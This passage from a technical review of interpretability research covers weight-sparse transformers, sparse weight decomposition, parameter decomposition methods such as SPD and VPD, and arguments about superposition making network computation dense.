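They simplified this circuit by removing parts that seemed redundant and scaling up the rest. They note that this can hide superposition, and they ran extra checks to argue that it did not do so here. They expect that this circuit would be difficult to trace without knowing the task, as would their third circuit, which tracks the type of a variable and has 100 edges around its seven attention channels.

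Still, the explanation of the bracket circuit predicted mistakes the researchers hadn't been told to look for. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15. A flat list of 10 tokens averages 0.1 and a nested list of 10 tokens averages 0.2, so the model gets both right. But a nested list of 20 tokens averages only 0.1, so the model should wrongly treat it as flat. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list should make the model wrongly treat the list as nested.

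Both mistakes occurred in the full, unpruned model. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests they count brackets in a similar way. These mistakes are better evidence for the circuit than its size, because the explanation could easily have failed on inputs outside the task it came from.

### What sparse models cost

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model that performs equally well. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks. Gao and colleagues report that Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second in its block-multiplying units and about 60 trillion everywhere else. Storing the zeros and multiplying by them is usually faster than skipping them.

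Better software would recover some of the loss, but training still has to calculate an update for every weight, because any weight at zero might become nonzero. Gao and colleagues also argue that even a chip designed for sparse networks couldn't match the efficiency of a dense one, since it would need extra wiring to route each weight individually. They conclude that nobody is likely to train a frontier model this way. In his post on the three kinds of sparsity, Leo Gao says that having to train a new model is a downside, which the team accepts because the circuits are so clean.

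They propose building a series of sparse models, the most capable roughly matching GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and searching them for patterns that also occur in larger models. This would work only if dense and sparse networks learn similar mechanisms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists the compute required and the limit of tens of millions of nonzero weights as open problems.

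Even in these sparse networks, concepts in the more complicated circuits are still spread over several nodes that also do other jobs. Some nodes carry information in how strongly they activate, so an explanation has to account for that as well as for when they switch on. For example, one node in the bracket circuit has three meaningful levels, for text outside any list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Complex behaviour in a more capable model would also produce very large circuits at this level of detail, and Gao and colleagues accept that some of it may have no simple description.

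### Bridges to dense models

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They train the sparse model alongside *bridges*, one before each attention layer and each MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and a linear decoder, which maps them back. The sparse model's channels act much like the features of an SAE, but they are also part of a network that does the computing.

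The training loss adds three terms to the sparse model's usual loss on predicting text:

- The translated activations have to match the other model's real ones, in both directions.
- If the dense model runs up to some layer and the sparse model finishes from the translated activations, the predictions have to match the dense model's.
- The same has to hold when the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes.

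With L places to switch, the two models can be mixed in 2ᴸ ways, so training covers only the mixtures with a single switch. The switching terms are meant to make the sparse model's intermediate steps correspond to the dense model's. If training matched only the final predictions, the two models could work in completely different ways.

To test the result, Gao and colleagues picked a meaningful channel in the sparse model and changed the dense model along the corresponding direction:

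change in dense activation = strength × (target value − current value) × direction of the channel

where the bridge gives the direction and the strength runs from 0 to 1. For a four-layer dense model reading a double-quoted string, they used a channel for the type of quotation mark and set its target to the value for a single-quoted string. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply.

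Their other test used a task where a colon follows "while True" and a new line follows "return True". They chose a channel that is strongly negative on lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except" and steered it towards its "while" value on lines ending in "return True". The dense model became more likely to predict a colon, though the effect was weaker than in the quotation mark test.

These tests show that the bridge finds directions that affect the dense model's output in the expected way, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit as the sparse model. A researcher could probably find a direction with a similar effect without a sparse model, by taking the difference between the dense model's average activations on single-quoted and double-quoted strings. A stronger test would be to remove one edge in the sparse model and check that the dense model loses the matching step of its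 computation. Gao and colleagues call their results preliminary, and training a sparse model coupled to a dense one still takes a lot of compute. They suggest training one only on a narrow set of important texts, such as cases of deception or refusal.

### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit covers one task, and the same weight may do other things in other tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single weight has a short description that holds across all of the model's training text.

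They set one weight to zero and find the tokens at which the model's predictions change most. A language model reads these passages and proposes up to 100 short Python functions, each of which says whether the weight should matter at a given token. To score a function, they keep the weight at zero except where the function is true, and calculate

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

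A recovery of 1 means the weight matters only where the function is true. The opposite test restores the weight everywhere except those places, which should recover nothing. The score is the smaller of the first recovery and 1 minus the recovery from the opposite test. A weight passes if it scores at least 0.75 with a function that is true of at most half of all tokens.

For example, zeroing one weight in Gao and colleagues' model raised the loss by 0.00042. The best function was true for the tokens "import" and "from". Restoring the weight on only those tokens reversed 100% of the increase, while restoring it on only the other tokens reversed none of it.

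Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim ran this test on samples of nonzero MLP weights from four models. Two of the models came from Drori, who trained a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture on simple stories. In the strictest version, a weight passes only if its average score on ten new samples of text is reliably high enough.

| Model | Passes on the original text | Passes on new text | Passes the strict test |
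|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison, because the Python model and Pythia differ in much more than sparsity. Weights in the sparse story model pass the strict test about six times as often as weights in the dense one. Weights also pass more often when removing them has a larger effect on the loss. Roughly a quarter of sparse-model weights pass among those whose removal changes the loss by at least 0.0001. The dense models have hardly any weights with that large an effect.

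Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that zero weights are trivially interpretable, so a large majority of a sparse model's parameters have an explanation. This is true but not very informative, since the nonzero weights do all the computing and at least 85% of them fail the strict test. However, the test probably misses some weights that have a clear role, because the functions depend only on a token and its near neighbours and can't easily express a condition such as "inside an open string". The pass rates also varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the functions, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

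A reader can learn from a description that passes the test when a weight matters, but not what the weight does. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The method gave each weight its own description, including separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits. A reader can see from these how the neuron detects numbers, but would still have to follow its outgoing weights to learn what the rest of the network does with the result.

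### Splitting a trained matrix into two sparse ones

Further training can make an existing model sparser, but it also changes how the model works. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) made GPT-2's attention layers sparser this way and found that the heads that mattered for a task afterwards only partly matched those that had mattered before.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, look for sparse connections in the weights of an existing model. Their method, SWD, approximates a trained matrix W by the product of two sparse matrices:

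W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit. Given the matrix's input h, written as a row of numbers, unit i computes zᵢ = h · (column i of A) and adds zᵢ × (row i of B) to the output. Each nonzero entry in A is an edge into a unit, and each nonzero entry in B is an edge out of one.

The product of two sparse matrices can equal a matrix that isn't sparse. A 4 × 4 matrix of ones has 16 nonzero entries, and removing any of them changes the result. Written as a column of four ones times a row of four ones, it takes only 8 nonzero entries. In this form, a single unit adds up the inputs and copies the sum to every output.

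SWD chooses A and B to

minimise the average of ‖hW − hAB‖² over a sample of inputs h

subject to (nonzero entries in A) + (nonzero entries in B) ≤ K

The sample comes from running the model on ordinary text, so errors count most in the directions the model uses most. A version that needs no text minimises ‖W − AB‖² instead. With K set to a quarter of the number of entries in W, that version approximated W more closely (relative error of 0.366 against 0.415) but worsened the model's predictions more.

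Finding the best solution is too hard in general, so Yan and colleagues use an approximate method from research on compressing networks. It fixes B and improves A, then fixes A and improves B, and repeats this up to 40 times. To improve a matrix, it fits that matrix by least squares, sets all but the largest entries to zero, and carries a correction for the resulting error into the next attempt. Finally, it keeps the pattern of zeros fixed and readjusts the remaining entries of one matrix.

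They first replaced one MLP output matrix at a time, in models from GPT-2 Small up to Qwen3.5-27B (27 billion parameters). In the largest model, SWD needed 2,048 tokens, while two transcoders trained on 67 million and 134 million tokens. With every method, the replacements changed the model's loss by less than 0.002, so this measure hardly distinguishes the methods. It is also little evidence of how they would scale to the rest of the model, because only one matrix changed.

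They then counted edges in circuits for tasks such as Greater-Than, ranking each method's units by attribution and keeping the top few. In one test on GPT-2 Small, which used zero ablation, a transcoder needed 184,320 edges to keep the full score and SWD needed 12,303. Each transcoder feature has 3,840 edges, connecting it to all 3,072 neurons and all 768 stream dimensions, so its circuit had 48 features. SWD's units averaged 768 edges at this setting, so its circuit had about 16 units. SWD's circuit therefore had about 15 times fewer edges because it had about a third as many units and each had about a fifth as many edges.

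That comparison slightly favours SWD, because at this setting its replacement was less accurate than the transcoder. SWD also used fewer edges when Yan and colleagues matched the two for accuracy. But they were using transcoders in an unusual way, to imitate one matrix. When they replaced the whole MLP layer, as transcoders normally do, the results were mixed, and the transcoder did about as well as SWD in several comparisons.

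The number of edges is a bigger concern. One SWD unit can have 768 edges, while the four components of the string-closing circuit have 41 between them. SWD's edges also lead to GPT-2's ordinary neurons and residual stream dimensions, most of which have no clear meaning, whereas the channels at both ends of an edge in a weight-sparse transformer are often interpretable.

### Replacing all of GPT-2

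Yan and colleagues next replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small at once, keeping 26.8 million nonzero weights, about 32% of the original number. Errors built up from layer to layer, and the loss was 3.90. They then trained the nonzero weights further on ordinary text without adding any connections, which lowered the loss to 3.44. A weight-sparse model that they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45. SWD used 20.6 million tokens, under 1% of the 2.9 billion that the sparse model used.

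The saving is real for anyone who already has a trained model, but the count leaves out the text that OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The extra training also rewards good predictions instead of agreement with GPT-2, so the final network may no longer match the model it was meant to explain.

The sparse model is also a poor substitute for Gao and colleagues' OpenAI models. Yan and colleagues trained it themselves, with activation sparsity switched off and at GPT-2's ordinary width. About 32% of its weights were nonzero, compared with 0.1% in the sparsest OpenAI models, and they evaluated it 58% of the way through its training schedule. At that density, a neuron still has hundreds of connections in each direction. So we can't tell from this result whether SWD can match the small circuits that come from extreme sparsity and extra width.

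On Greater-Than and a task about gendered pronouns, the two networks needed similar numbers of edges. On indirect object identification and a task about code documentation, removing the sparse model's circuit hardly affected its answers, or even improved them, whereas removing SWD's circuits still made answers worse. This may be because Yan and colleagues allowed only MLP neurons into the sparse model's circuits, but SWD's units also came from the attention matrices. Identifying the indirect object requires moving a name from one token to another, which only attention can do.

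They also had a language model label six high-ranking units from a Greater-Than circuit, using the passages that activated each unit most. Four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, one to commas and one to the names of species. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the passages came from only 2,048 tokens of text and many of the published examples are about lobsters.

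Yan and colleagues caution that the units are not unique, since a different sample of text, starting point or value of K could give different ones. SWD also limits only the edges. Each zᵢ is a weighted sum with no threshold, and nothing in the objective pushes it towards zero, so all 768 units for a matrix can be active on every token. To explain one prediction, a researcher still has to find out which units matter for it.

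## Splitting parameters into sparsely used components

Each of SWD's units has few edges, but all the units can be active at once. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and elsewhere instead let units of the same form have any number of nonzero entries, but aim for the network to need only a few units on any one token. They call this *parameter decomposition*.

### Why start from the weights

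SAEs describe only activations. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* compares activations to a model's thoughts, and points out that reading a thought does not explain how it arose. A transcoder imitates an MLP's computation, but it uses its own features instead of the MLP's neurons. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) says this makes it hard to trace an explanation back to the weights. A researcher who has found an interesting transcoder feature doesn't know which weights to change to alter the behaviour. It is also hard to predict what the real network will do on text unlike the transcoder's training text.

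They also argue that a wide replacement layer can represent functions that the original layer can't. It can therefore reproduce the MLP's outputs through a different mechanism, unless the researcher has correctly guessed the form of the network's computation in advance. Parameter decomposition avoids this guess because its components are pieces of the original weights. Any selection of them adds up to weights that the original network could have had, and a researcher can run the network with those weights.

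This rules out mechanisms that the architecture can't express, but it doesn't determine which pieces are right. Even a single matrix can be written as a sum of simpler matrices in infinitely many ways, so the decomposition depends on which one training selects.

### Whole copies of the network, then rank-one pieces

The first method of this kind was Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), from 2025. Each *parameter component* has a number for every weight in the network, and the components add up to the original weights. For example, a weight of 0.5 might be the sum of 0.7 from one component, −0.2 from another, and zero from the rest. A weight can therefore belong to several mechanisms at once, which the weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues are meant to prevent.

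On each input, APD estimates how much each component contributes to the output:

contribution ≈ Σ (component's share of a weight) × (derivative of the output with respect to that weight)

where the sum runs over all the weights. It keeps the components with the largest estimates, up to a number k that the researcher sets, and runs the network on their sum. Training reduces the difference between this output and the original one. Another penalty pushes the active components towards low *rank*. A rank-one matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row, so it reads one direction and writes one direction. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and its rank is the smallest number it takes.

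APD is expensive because every component is as big as the network. Its estimates also share the weakness of attribution patching.

Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), from later in 2025, addressed both problems. It splits each weight matrix W separately into rank-one *subcomponents*:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …

Subcomponent c works like a unit in SWD, with V_c as its *read direction* and U_c as its *write direction*. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. For the language model described below, storing 38,912 APD components would take about a trillion numbers, while storing the same number of subcomponents takes about 120 million.

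SPD also replaces the derivative estimates with actual removal. A second network, trained at the same time as the subcomponents, gives each subcomponent a *causal importance* g between 0 and 1 at every token. A value of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent there, and 0 means that removing it should make no difference. SPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a *mask*,

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1, and runs the network on the masked weights. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1, so the subcomponent may be absent, present or partly present. Training keeps the output close to the original model's while pushing the importances towards 0.

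### Removable in any combination

Bushnaq and colleagues give two reasons why a simpler test, setting every unneeded subcomponent to 0 and checking the output once, is too lenient. Most circuit searches use this simpler test.

One problem with testing subcomponents by removing them together is that their effects can cancel. Suppose subcomponent A raises a token's score by 5 and subcomponent B lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so that test alone would suggest that the model uses neither. But removing only one of them changes the score by 5, so the model is using both.

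The other is a decomposition that is just a lookup table. For each text in the training data, it has a component that makes the network give the right output on that text, and this is the only component the text is said to need. One further component makes up the difference between the sum of these and the original weights. The decomposition reproduces every output exactly using one component per text, but building it doesn't require looking inside the network. It fails if the supposedly unneeded components have to be removable in any combination, because switching on a few hundred of them changes the output.

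The stricter requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If the network needs the set of components S₁ for one text and S₂ for another, it should handle both texts correctly using S₁ and S₂ together. A researcher could then merge explanations of single predictions into an account of a whole behaviour. This isn't guaranteed to work when each prompt has a separate circuit.

SPD's random masks cover many combinations but rarely the worst ones. In the example above, separate random masks on A and B change the score by about 1.7 on average, while keeping A and removing B changes it by 5. With 20 such pairs, the random changes partly cancel and typically total about 9, but the worst combination changes the score by 100. Bushnaq and colleagues found that training with random masks alone produced decompositions in which a deliberate search could find masks that made the predictions worse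 than random guessing.

### The five losses of VPD

Their remedy is *adVersarial Parameter Decomposition* (VPD), which they published in May 2026. It keeps SPD's subcomponents, importances and masks. It also stores, for each matrix, the remainder between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents, and treats this remainder as something the model never needs. Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

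1. The *stochastic reconstruction loss* is the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the model with random masks.
2. The *adversarial reconstruction loss* is the same divergence with masks that an optimiser has adjusted to make it as large as possible.
3. The *importance minimality loss* penalises every importance above 0.
4. The *frequency minimality loss* adds an extra penalty for subcomponents that the model needs often.
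5. The last loss is the mean squared size of the entries in the remainder.

For the two minimality losses, let N be the number of tokens in a batch, and for subcomponent c let

S_c = Σ g_cᵖ

where the sum runs over the tokens in the batch. Then

importance minimality = (1/N) Σ S_c

frequency minimality = (1/N) Σ S_c log₂(1 + S_c)

where both sums run over the subcomponents. The exponent p starts at 2 and falls steadily to 0.4 during training. At 2, an importance of 0.1 costs only 0.01. At 0.4 it costs about 0.4, so by the end of training it is cheap to be at exactly 0 and expensive to be slightly above it.

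The frequency loss encourages training to separate unrelated mechanisms that share a subcomponent. Limiting each subcomponent to rank one doesn't always separate them, because two unrelated mechanisms sometimes add up to a rank-one matrix. Suppose the model needs such a subcomponent on 1,000 tokens of a batch, 500 for each mechanism. Splitting it in two leaves the importance loss unchanged, since the total is still 1,000. But S log₂(1 + S) falls from about 9,970 for one subcomponent to about 8,970 for the two together, so the frequency loss favors the split. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this formula mostly by trial and error, though they also motivate it by counting the bits needed to describe the subcomponents. They are not confident that it is the best choice.

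The adversarial loss can also be too strict. For example, 1,000 mechanisms that are inactive on some text might each add 0.01 or −0.01 to a score because of superposition. Together they typically shift the score by about 0.3, which is harmless, but an optimiser that removes only the negative ones shifts it by about 5. Most people would still say the model isn't using those mechanisms.

The signs of such noise vary from text to text, so masks that exploit it on one text don't work on the next, whereas A and B cancel wherever the model uses them. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the optimiser use one set of masks for a whole batch of texts. In training, they carry the masks over from one batch to the next and update them only three times per step. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough, and their published decomposition breaks down when the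 optimiser gets enough steps.

The importances come from a separate network that reads the activations entering all 24 of the model's weight matrices at every token, including tokens that come later in the text. Going by its published dimensions, it has roughly 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps explain. Using this network weakens the contrast with activation-based methods a little, because the components belong to the original model but the network uses activations to decide which of them count on a given token. The masks limit how much it can distort the result, because it can only choose among existing subcomponents, and its choice has to work under many different settings of the others.

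### A language model in ten thousand pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a transformer with four layers, 768 dimensions and 67 million parameters, which they trained on The Pile, a large public collection of text. They decomposed 24 matrices, which together hold about 28 million weights. Each layer has six of them: the attention layer's query, key, value and output matrices, and the matrices into and out of the MLP's neurons. They left out the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions.

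They allowed 38,912 subcomponents. After training, 9,972 of these were alive, meaning their average importance was above one millionth. The model needed an average of 205 per token.

| Layer | Subcomponents allowed | Alive | Needed per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

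The 24 matrices have a combined rank of up to 18,432, so 205 is about 1% of the directions the model could use. Running the model on only the needed subcomponents raises its loss from 2.71 to about 2.94.

VPD's subcomponents seem to be about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. In one test, a language model is given several passages that activate a unit and one that doesn't, and has to pick out the odd one. After very small importances were removed, the subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way.

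VPD's subcomponents also split much less than transcoder features do. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with half, twice and four times as many allowed subcomponents, and between 6,500 and 7,000 were alive each time. They used a stricter count here, which requires a subcomponent to activate at least once in a million tokens. The number of live transcoder features rose roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary. In another comparison, 57% of the features in a transcoder with about 4,000 entries had more than one close match in a transcoder with about 32,000, while only 2.7% of subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one in the largest. The removal requirement should produce this result. If VPD split a mechanism into narrow copies for different contexts, the masks would still turn on copies marked as unneeded, which would distort the output.

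However, different random starts lead to fairly different subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the training and matched each subcomponent to the most similar one from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, compared with about 0.13 before training. For transcoders trained in the usual way, it was 0.81 for the features of single-layer transcoders and 0.61 for those of cross-layer transcoders. They suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions and that faithfulness matters more than agreement between runs. If so, it is harder to claim that these subcomponents are *the* mechanisms of the network.

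### From "princess" to "her"

To study one prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues keep the subcomponents fixed and train new importances for a single prompt, so that a subcomponent counts only if it matters to that prediction. They then connect the subcomponents that remain with edges. The edge from subcomponent a to subcomponent b is a's contribution to b's activation, as defined earlier, multiplied by a's importance. They block any influence that passes through a third subcomponent, so each edge measures a direct contribution.

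On the prompt "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The graph for this prediction has 150 subcomponents, and the two largest contributions come from separate pathways. In the first pathway, two subcomponents in the first MLP layer respond to something female about "princess", and the last attention layer carries this information to "lost". Deleting the last subcomponent in this pathway from the full model makes "his" the most likely next word. In the second pathway, subcomponents in the third MLP layer respond to the verb "lost" and raise the scores of object pronouns.

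The explanation is imperfect because one subcomponent in the "princess" pathway is active on female names and text about women, but also in various other contexts, especially scientific ones.

For comparison, they also built a graph by the more lenient method, in which everything unneeded is absent. It has only six subcomponents, almost exactly the ones in the two pathways, and these six give "her" a probability of 0.895. But when an optimiser was free to choose the masks on the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six push the model towards "her" without suppressing the other subcomponents that push it towards something else. Building the graph with random masks instead of an optimiser gave 14 subcomponents, and that graph failed just as badly.

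The result was similar on the prompt "< u , v >", where the model has to close the angle bracket. The graph had 158 subcomponents by the strict method and 14 by the lenient one. Most of the 158 seem to specialise in closing brackets and similar marks. Deleting two that matter particularly for choosing the angle bracket lowered its probability from 0.547 to 0.046. The model shifted to other closing marks, so it still seemed to detect that something was open.

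Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that most published circuits have the same flaw as the graph with six subcomponents, because most searches test a circuit with everything else ablated in one fixed way. This is a fair criticism of claims that a small circuit is the whole mechanism. The criticism matters less for only explaining what drives a prediction on ordinary text, because no ordinary text would produce the masks the optimiser finds.

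The larger graphs aren't complete either. With worst-case masks, the 150 subcomponents still give "her" a probability of only 0.443. On their own, they give it 1.000, far above the model's 0.586. Their training rewarded a high probability for "her" rather than a match to the model's probability, so it could discard subcomponents that make the model less confident.

### Rewriting one piece by hand

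If a component really is a piece of the network's machinery, a researcher should be able to change what it does. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with emoticons. They found six subcomponents in the third MLP layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and little or not at all to a colon elsewhere. They picked one and replaced its write direction with the direction that raises the score of the letter "o":

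W′ = W − (U + αu)Vᵀ

Here u is the direction for "o", scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength of the edit. The subtraction replaces the old write direction U with −αu. The minus sign is needed because this subcomponent's reading is negative on emoticons, so the two negatives cancel. The edit requires no training, and the edited model tends to turn every emoticon into a surprised face, such as ":o".

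Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a low-rank matrix to add to one of the model's weight matrices. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did but disturbed text in general more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. They say that they picked a favourable example and that the manual edit was the first editing method they tried.

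Goodfire's summary presents the edit as evidence that VPD finds real mechanisms. The edit worked because the subcomponent's read direction picks out emoticons, so it is good evidence that VPD identified what the subcomponent responds to. But the researchers discarded the original write direction, so the result is little evidence that they understood what the subcomponent used to do. Both baselines were fine-tuning, so it would be useful to know whether the same edit works as well with a neuron or a transcoder feature.

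### Few components or few connections

VPD limits how many subcomponents the model needs on each token. It differs from most of the methods described so far because none of its five losses involves a connection between two subcomponents. A Jacobian SAE has a penalty on each pair of features, and Drori's transcoder has a mask on each pair. The Local Interaction Basis, an earlier method whose first author was also Bushnaq, chose its axes to make the interactions between layers sparse.

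Needing few subcomponents limits the number of connections on a single token. The model needs 205 subcomponents across 24 matrices, or about 8.5 per matrix, so there are roughly 70 pairs of needed subcomponents between the two matrices of an MLP layer, compared with 1,024 pairs of features between two SAEs with 32 active features each. However, subcomponents that write to the residual stream can influence any later layer directly. If the needed subcomponents are spread evenly within each layer, there are about 5,000 possible direct connections at one token position, not counting those attention makes between positions.

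Training does not make these connections zero. As with transcoder features, the strength of a connection comes from the dot product of one subcomponent's write direction and the other's read direction. With thousands of directions in 768 dimensions, most pairs will overlap slightly. The subcomponents are also dense in the weights. A subcomponent of an MLP matrix can connect to all 768 residual stream dimensions and all 3,072 neurons, as many as a transcoder feature.

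There are still reasons to expect fewer strong connections than this. VPD rarely splits a mechanism into near-copies, so a subcomponent doesn't need separate connections from dozens of them, as Drori's latent for capitalised words after "of" did. The removal requirement should also help, because if the output stays the same whatever happens to an unneeded subcomponent, its connections to the needed ones can't matter much on that token. Bushnaq and colleagues also speculate that it is hard for many subcomponents to be removable if many of them interact. None of this limits the connections among subcomponents that the model needs at the same time.

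They made a preliminary check on the matrices into the MLP neurons. Two subcomponents can interact there if they feed the same neurons on the same tokens, because each neuron's response to one then depends on the other. For subcomponents c and d, they multiply two ratios:

interaction = (Σ |U_c||U_d| / Σ U_c²) × (Σ |a_c||a_d| / Σ a_c²)

The first pair of sums runs over neurons, where U is each subcomponent's weight to the neuron. The second pair runs over tokens, where a is each subcomponent's activation multiplied by its importance. For example, suppose c feeds two neurons and d feeds one of those and a third, all with weight 1. The first ratio is then ½. If d is active on half of the tokens where c is active, and equally strongly, the second ratio is also ½ and the interaction is ¼. A subcomponent's interaction with itself is 1.

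In the first layer, most pairs scored far below 1. Many of the high scores were between subcomponents that a clustering algorithm had already grouped into one larger component. Others came from a few subcomponents that interact with almost everything. The second layer had many more strong interactions, possibly because VPD didn't decompose it properly. Bushnaq and colleagues call the measure crude because it doesn't show how much an interaction affects the output. It also covers only how subcomponents interact at the neurons, not the connections from the neurons to the subcomponents on the other side.

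The published graphs don't show how sparse those connections are, because the researchers measure a graph's size by its number of subcomponents. A graph with 150 subcomponents could have a few hundred important edges or several thousand. Some subcomponents probably have very many important edges. In the bracket graph, for example, one subcomponent in the last attention layer seems to act like a constant and contributes strongly to many others. Deleting it essentially destroys the prediction.

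A short list of edges would not be a full explanation either. Bushnaq and colleagues stress that the model's output can't be calculated from one of their graphs without the model itself. An edge records how much one subcomponent contributed to another on one prompt, but not the rule for calculating the second from other values of the first. That rule should be easy to find for subcomponents that read from the stream, because it is nearly a weighted sum. It should be harder to find for those that read from an MLP's neurons, because each activation combines up to 3,072 neurons, each of which may depend on several earlier subcomponents at once.

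Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a short list of the weights in use is only a proxy for a short description of the computation, and that they lack a good general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is. One could test the connections directly by ranking the edges between needed subcomponents, deleting all but the strongest, and measuring how quickly the predictions get worse as more edges are deleted, much as Fillingham and colleagues did for Jacobian SAEs. If a few hundred edges were enough, sparse use of the weights would also produce sparse connections, but if the model needed thousands, VPD would need a sixth loss to make the connections sparse.

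## The case that network computation is dense

Even the most careful decompositions so far leave a lot of connections. Bushnaq and colleagues needed 150 subcomponents to explain one word of a five-word sentence, and the latents in Drori's transcoder had about 100 inputs each. Perhaps the methods are fine and the networks really are dense. People who suspect this may be making any of three claims:

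- No sparse graph exists for a trained network, whatever units a researcher chooses.
- A sparse graph exists, but it is too large for anyone to read.
- Only a different network, trained to be sparse, has a sparse graph.

A sparse graph always exists, because any network can be written as a diagram of NAND gates. The more serious claim is that no sparse graph predicts the network's behaviour accurately if its nodes must be quantities a researcher can read off the activations or weights.

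### Computing more functions than there are neurons

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed that a layer can use superposition to compute as well as to store features. In its test problem, a layer receives m features that are each on or off and has to compute the AND of every pair. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which takes 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

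Their solution gives each neuron a random subset of the features, all with weight 1, and a bias of −1. The neuron's output is the number of active features in its subset minus 1, or 0 if none are active. Averaging the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both features A and B gives the AND of A and B.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 neurons, each feature has a 5% chance of being in each subset, and five features are on. About 25 neurons have both A and B in their subsets. The average over those neurons is about

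- 1.15 if A and B are both on;
- 0.2 if only one of them is on;
- 0.02 if neither is on.

So 10,000 neurons can compute what would otherwise take half a million. The extra 0.15 and the 0.2 are noise from other active features that happen to be in the same subsets. Hänni and colleagues prove that this noise shrinks roughly as 1/√d, where d is the number of neurons. The method only works if few features are on. If 100 were on, the averages would be about 5.9 when both A and B were on and 5.0 when only one was, and random variation would often hide the difference.

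In this layer, each neuron takes input from about 50 features and helps compute about 1,225 ANDs, so every weight is used for more than one function. Hänni and colleagues expect that networks relying heavily on superposition will have few features confined to one or a few neurons.

The noise is worse if the inputs are in superposition. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, put it at about √(k/d) for k active features stored in d dimensions, which gives the 0.18 calculated earlier for 32 features in 1,000 dimensions. They also worked out how many dimensions a layer needs to compute every pairwise AND correctly at once, assuming random feature directions. For 32 active features out of 32,000, their formulas give roughly 3,000 dimensions with a finite-size correction and 5,000 without it. A network with a narrower stream would have to compute fewer ANDs or tolerate some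 errors.

Errors would also build up from layer to layer, so between the computing layers Hänni and colleagues add layers that reduce the noise. With these extra layers, a network of width d can imitate a sparse circuit of width about d^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. A network 10,000 neurons wide could therefore imitate a circuit with around a million features per layer.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves, by counting bits, that n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. For example, specifying which two of 32,000 features an AND takes as inputs requires about 29 bits. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of 8-bit weights holds 8 million bits, so it can specify at most about 280,000 arbitrarily chosen ANDs. A network near this limit needs nearly all its weights, so deleting most of them would destroy some of its functions.

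This is a strong argument that trained networks need dense weights, but their computational graphs could still be sparse. In the example, each AND has only two inputs when the nodes are features instead of neurons. This supports the reply, which Gao and colleagues also mention, that a dense network approximates a much larger sparse one.

However, Hänni and colleagues prove only that a dense network can work this way. Their proofs cover features that are either on or off, and rarely on, and they say it is an open question whether a significant fraction of real features are sparse. They also prove that, for every pair of features, some weighted sum of the neurons in a wide layer with random weights gives their AND. A researcher could therefore find a tidy graph of ANDs in a layer that has learned nothing, which is why Farnik and colleagues' comparison with re-initialised networks was worth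 making.

### Features that are often on

SAE dictionaries usually contain some dense latents, which are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE training creates them. They took activations from a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions of all the SAE latents active on more than 10% of tokens, and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. Removing the directions of the same number of non-dense latents did not have this effect, so the density comes from the model.

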